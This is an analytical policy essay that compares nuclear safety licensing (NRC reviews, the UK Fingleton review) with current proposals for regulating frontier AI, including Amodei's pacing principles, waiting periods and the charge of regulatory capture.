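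Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, defend careful and independent licensing. They say AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. In their account, this mismatch has led governments and companies to look for ways to speed up licensing:

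- weakening long-established limits, such as the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable;
- reducing the independence of regulators in the name of national security;
- using language models to write licensing documents.

Their main argument is that licensing is meant to make an applicant work out why the plant is safe, compare possible designs and explain the reasoning to others. The documents record that work, and using a language model to produce them faster is no substitute for doing it. They also draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who held that science can estimate a risk but that deciding how much risk to accept also depends on public values. On this view, a government that relaxes the limits to win an AI race is making a choice for people who may not share its priorities.

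The best evidence for independent review comes from the EPR reactor, whose designers treated two related computer platforms as independent of each other until British regulators objected. The evidence for long reviews is weaker, since the NRC's lengthy review of the digital system at the Oconee nuclear plant still missed some problems.

Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that Basia Sall, an NRC official, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening the agency's licensing reviews. Faster reviews do not answer Guerra and Khlaaf's objection, which is about understanding. A fair test would plant errors in mock applications and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without AI.

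### The case against it

The Trump administration, by contrast, blamed the NRC in Executive Order 14300 for protecting Americans from remote risks without enough regard for how such caution harms the country. Plant owners and their suppliers complained more narrowly that the agency's late decisions and demands for documents deterred digital upgrades.

A fuller version of the argument comes from Britain, where the prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a review of nuclear regulation. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, called the country the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and said regulation was central to its decline. Fingleton gave three reasons:

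- The system punishes failure but cannot reward success, so everyone avoids risk.
- It values procedure over results, so people can excuse a poor outcome by showing that they followed the process.
- Neither regulators nor operators gain by serving the wider public interest.

A single defence project can face as many as six regulators, none of them in charge. Fingleton recommended that one commission make the final decision on major nuclear projects, and that the government, instead of individual regulators, set a national standard for tolerable risk.

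Fingleton also wanted safety cases to go back to being documents that operators use, instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Guerra and Khlaaf would probably agree, since they also object to safety documents that nobody has thought through. They blame haste, while Fingleton blames the demands of the approval process, and both could be right. They disagree more sharply over who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Fingleton thinks elected governments should set the level and make regulators follow it. Guerra and Khlaaf agree that the choice is partly political, but they fear governments will use it to serve industry.

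Fingleton's own account shows the limits of the review as evidence. It says that the British nuclear sector has an "excellent safety record" and highly trusted regulators, and that the review does not intend to weaken safety. Fingleton expects safety to improve as simpler processes free people to work on the largest risks, which is plausible but still a prediction. To encourage people to speak openly, the main text does not cite consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, so readers cannot easily check how typical the examples are.

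The review also covers subjects from reactor design to marine conservation, and barely addresses whether caution over software was excessive. Britain settled its objections to the EPR's control systems years before Finland did. British industry mainly objected to procedures. The Nuclear Industry Association's *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report* criticised "costly and bureaucratic processes" but called the country's standards of regulation "world renowned". The American supplier GE Hitachi had made a similar distinction in 2018.

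### Is AI ordinary software?

The NRC would treat a learned model in a reactor as one more program. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks lawmakers have wrongly seen AI as an ordinary technology. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or used badly. He prefers an approach like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Outside testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and the government could block its release. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter control. Khlaaf had criticized comparing AI to weapons.

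Others think AI should not get special treatment. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a nuclear framework raises unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. It addresses controls on the spread of nuclear weapons, so its argument does not apply directly to reactor safety. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) also favors governing AI through existing laws in each industry.

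The NRC's digital policy is a rule for one sector, and it works without settling what kind of thing AI is. Because a plant has a limited set of equipment and a list of accidents to analyze, analysts can work out what happens if its software fails. They can use the same method for an agent with a few tools inside a plant, but not for a general-purpose model, because its developer has no list of everything customers might connect it to. The case for treating AI as ordinary software is therefore much stronger for a controller in a known plant than for the model behind it.

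### What Amodei proposed in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026) describes the principles in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The table compares them with the NRC's review of a new protection system.

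| | NRC review of a protection system | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A plan to replace the system | Training a new frontier model or using it inside the company |
| Who does the checking | NRC staff | Government agencies or testers they license, plus evaluators inside the company |
| What happens without a decision | The owner may not install the system | Not settled: the government can block a model, but Amodei does not say that every model needs approval |
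| Time involved | Two to five years in three large cases | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one |
| What the applicant must show | The plant stays safe if the software fails | The model does not pose an unacceptable risk |
| Independent backup | Usually required for the most important functions | Not among the five principles |

Amodei's proposal is closest to nuclear regulation in giving the government the power to say no. Its embedded evaluators also resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plants. But the evidence is very different, because Amodei would have testers look for dangerous abilities in the model, while the NRC avoided relying on clean test results.

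AI also lacks an accepted limit like the 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit that a fuel rod must not exceed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's figures in reply. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that it takes no account of the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Engineers know roughly how hot a fuel rod can get before it fails, but nobody knows the loss at which a model becomes dangerous.

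Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod" for AI that speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because companies kept doing research with their best existing model, which was only slightly worse than the new one. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but companies' ability to continue research with existing models would matter under many others. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that AI development needs to slow for many years and that companies should pause as soon as possible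 while governments seek an international agreement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason, which is that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. If testing costs every company $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and half at one that earns $20 million. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier Amodei essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

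Fixed costs mattered in nuclear regulation. Being first was expensive, but a supplier with an approved platform could sell it again, as Westinghouse did with Common Q at Vogtle and Limerick. However, the established nuclear companies mostly asked for looser rules. They paid to meet the requirements and had few small rivals to keep out, so their behavior is weak evidence about AI companies that ask for rules.

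Amodei's plan covers frontier models, so a law that followed it might exempt most of the small models that Sacks mentions. That would weaken the charge of regulatory capture but leave a gap, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note. A size threshold also doesn't measure the harm a system could do. Under the NRC's grading, a tiny controller for emergency pumps gets more scrutiny than a large program that finds documents.

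Amodei's views on state laws and liability also make regulatory capture harder to argue. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Nuclear companies have more protection on both points, because states may not set their own radiation safety standards for reactors and the Price-Anderson Act limits what companies have to pay after an accident.

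### A commission or a club?

The legal scholar Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, cites the NRC as a precedent for a new AI agency. The agency would have five members and the power to investigate, make rules and impose fines. Sunstein leaves open whether it should also issue licenses. Sunstein would ideally make it independent of the president, but thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make that unlikely to be lawful. An AI agency modeled on the NRC might therefore lack the independence that Guerra and Khlaaf value most.

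*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article by Bhardwaj, suggests that AI companies learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. The companies have a motive, since one firm's disaster would damage them all. American plant owners acted on the same motive when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept its legal powers. The institute's database of failures appears to have gaps.

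### Did slow review make reactors safer?

Supporters of strict review can point out that the United States has had no known accident caused by failed protection software. But the same is true of countries that adopted digital safety systems earlier. Long reviews could explain the lack of accidents, but so could backups, simple designs, rigorous testing or luck.

Counting accidents will not settle whether slow review makes digital safety systems more reliable. If slow review halved the chance of failure from 2 in 1,000 demands to 1 in 1,000, a researcher would need about 23,500 demands on each group of systems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. American reactors trip unexpectedly about 43 times a year, so even if every trip tested one group, collecting that group's data would take more than 500 years.

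Records of what reviewers found would be more useful. Researchers could list every dangerous defect found during the reviews of Oconee, Diablo Canyon and Limerick, with the month it was found and who found it. The extra time improved safety if reviewers were still finding serious defects in the third year, but not if they spent the late months mostly on missing documents. Researchers could also compare reviews of the product that GE Hitachi sold to several plants, because some reviews were shorter than others. If the longer reviews found no defects that the shorter ones had missed, the case for slow reviews would be much weaker.

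### Do strict rules push new technology into unregulated uses?

Owners of American plants put digital technology into turbine and feedwater controls but kept analog protection systems. Stricter rules for protection systems may have pushed the technology into those controls, but it also saves more money there, so owners might have made the same choice under equal rules. The change may even have improved safety, since better feedwater control means fewer emergencies for the protection system to handle. Rules that push technology elsewhere do harm only if the new use is more dangerous or the old equipment left behind is worse.

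For AI, the worry is that companies facing slow approval to use agents in reactors would put them into water systems or chemical works instead, where nobody reviews them in advance. No nuclear evidence bears directly on this. It would help to know whether the same suppliers offered their control software to less regulated industries first, and whether they gave the rules as their reason. If the rules caused the shift, one would also expect reactor owners to install more digital protection systems after the 2023 policy and the alternate review process, even when the savings are no larger than before.

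A threshold for frontier models would provide a cleaner test. If developers began training more models just below the threshold and fewer just above it than in earlier years, the rule would be changing their behavior. Researchers would then have to find out whether the models below the threshold caused more harm than the ones they replaced.

### Does caution without a path to approval invite political reversal?

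On this view, regulators who cannot say what would satisfy them eventually lose control of their rules. In the United States, years of late decisions came before Executive Order 14300 and the November 2026 draft on digital upgrades.

The sequence alone does not prove the cause. The NRC had begun loosening its digital rules long before the order, and the broad proposal that followed it was not aimed at digital control systems. Guerra and Khlaaf attribute the change instead to the AI industry's demand for electricity. If they are right, a clearer path for digital equipment would have made little difference.

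Britain also complicates the argument, because a clear path in one technical area did not protect its regulatory system from complaints about the rest. Its fixed limit on reliability claims had made clear to Sizewell B's owner what evidence it needed, but the government is still overhauling nuclear regulation. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* counts 47 recommendations, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that ministers are taking all of them forward and expect to finish by the end of 2027. A clear path to approval can also be followed by stricter rules. US aviation regulators had offered manufacturers such a path, and Congress tightened the rules for the regulator after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

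To settle the question, researchers would need to compare many regulators on how long reviews took, whether applicants knew the criteria beforehand, and whether politicians later intervened, while accounting for energy prices, accidents and changes of government. Finland would be a useful case because its regulator was slow to approve Olkiluoto 3. Drafts and correspondence behind the 2025 order could also show whether officials cited digital upgrades.

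A waiting period of 60 to 90 days ends on a set date, while a limit that applies until a laboratory understands its models well enough ends only when somebody certifies that it does. Lorica asks who would set the criteria for that decision and who would make it. Amodei wants any power to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process". Stanton reports that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and quotes a professor who expects the administration to veto AI regulation. If a law does pass, later governments may treat its fixed waiting periods differently from its open-ended limits, which would be better evidence than the nuclear history provides.
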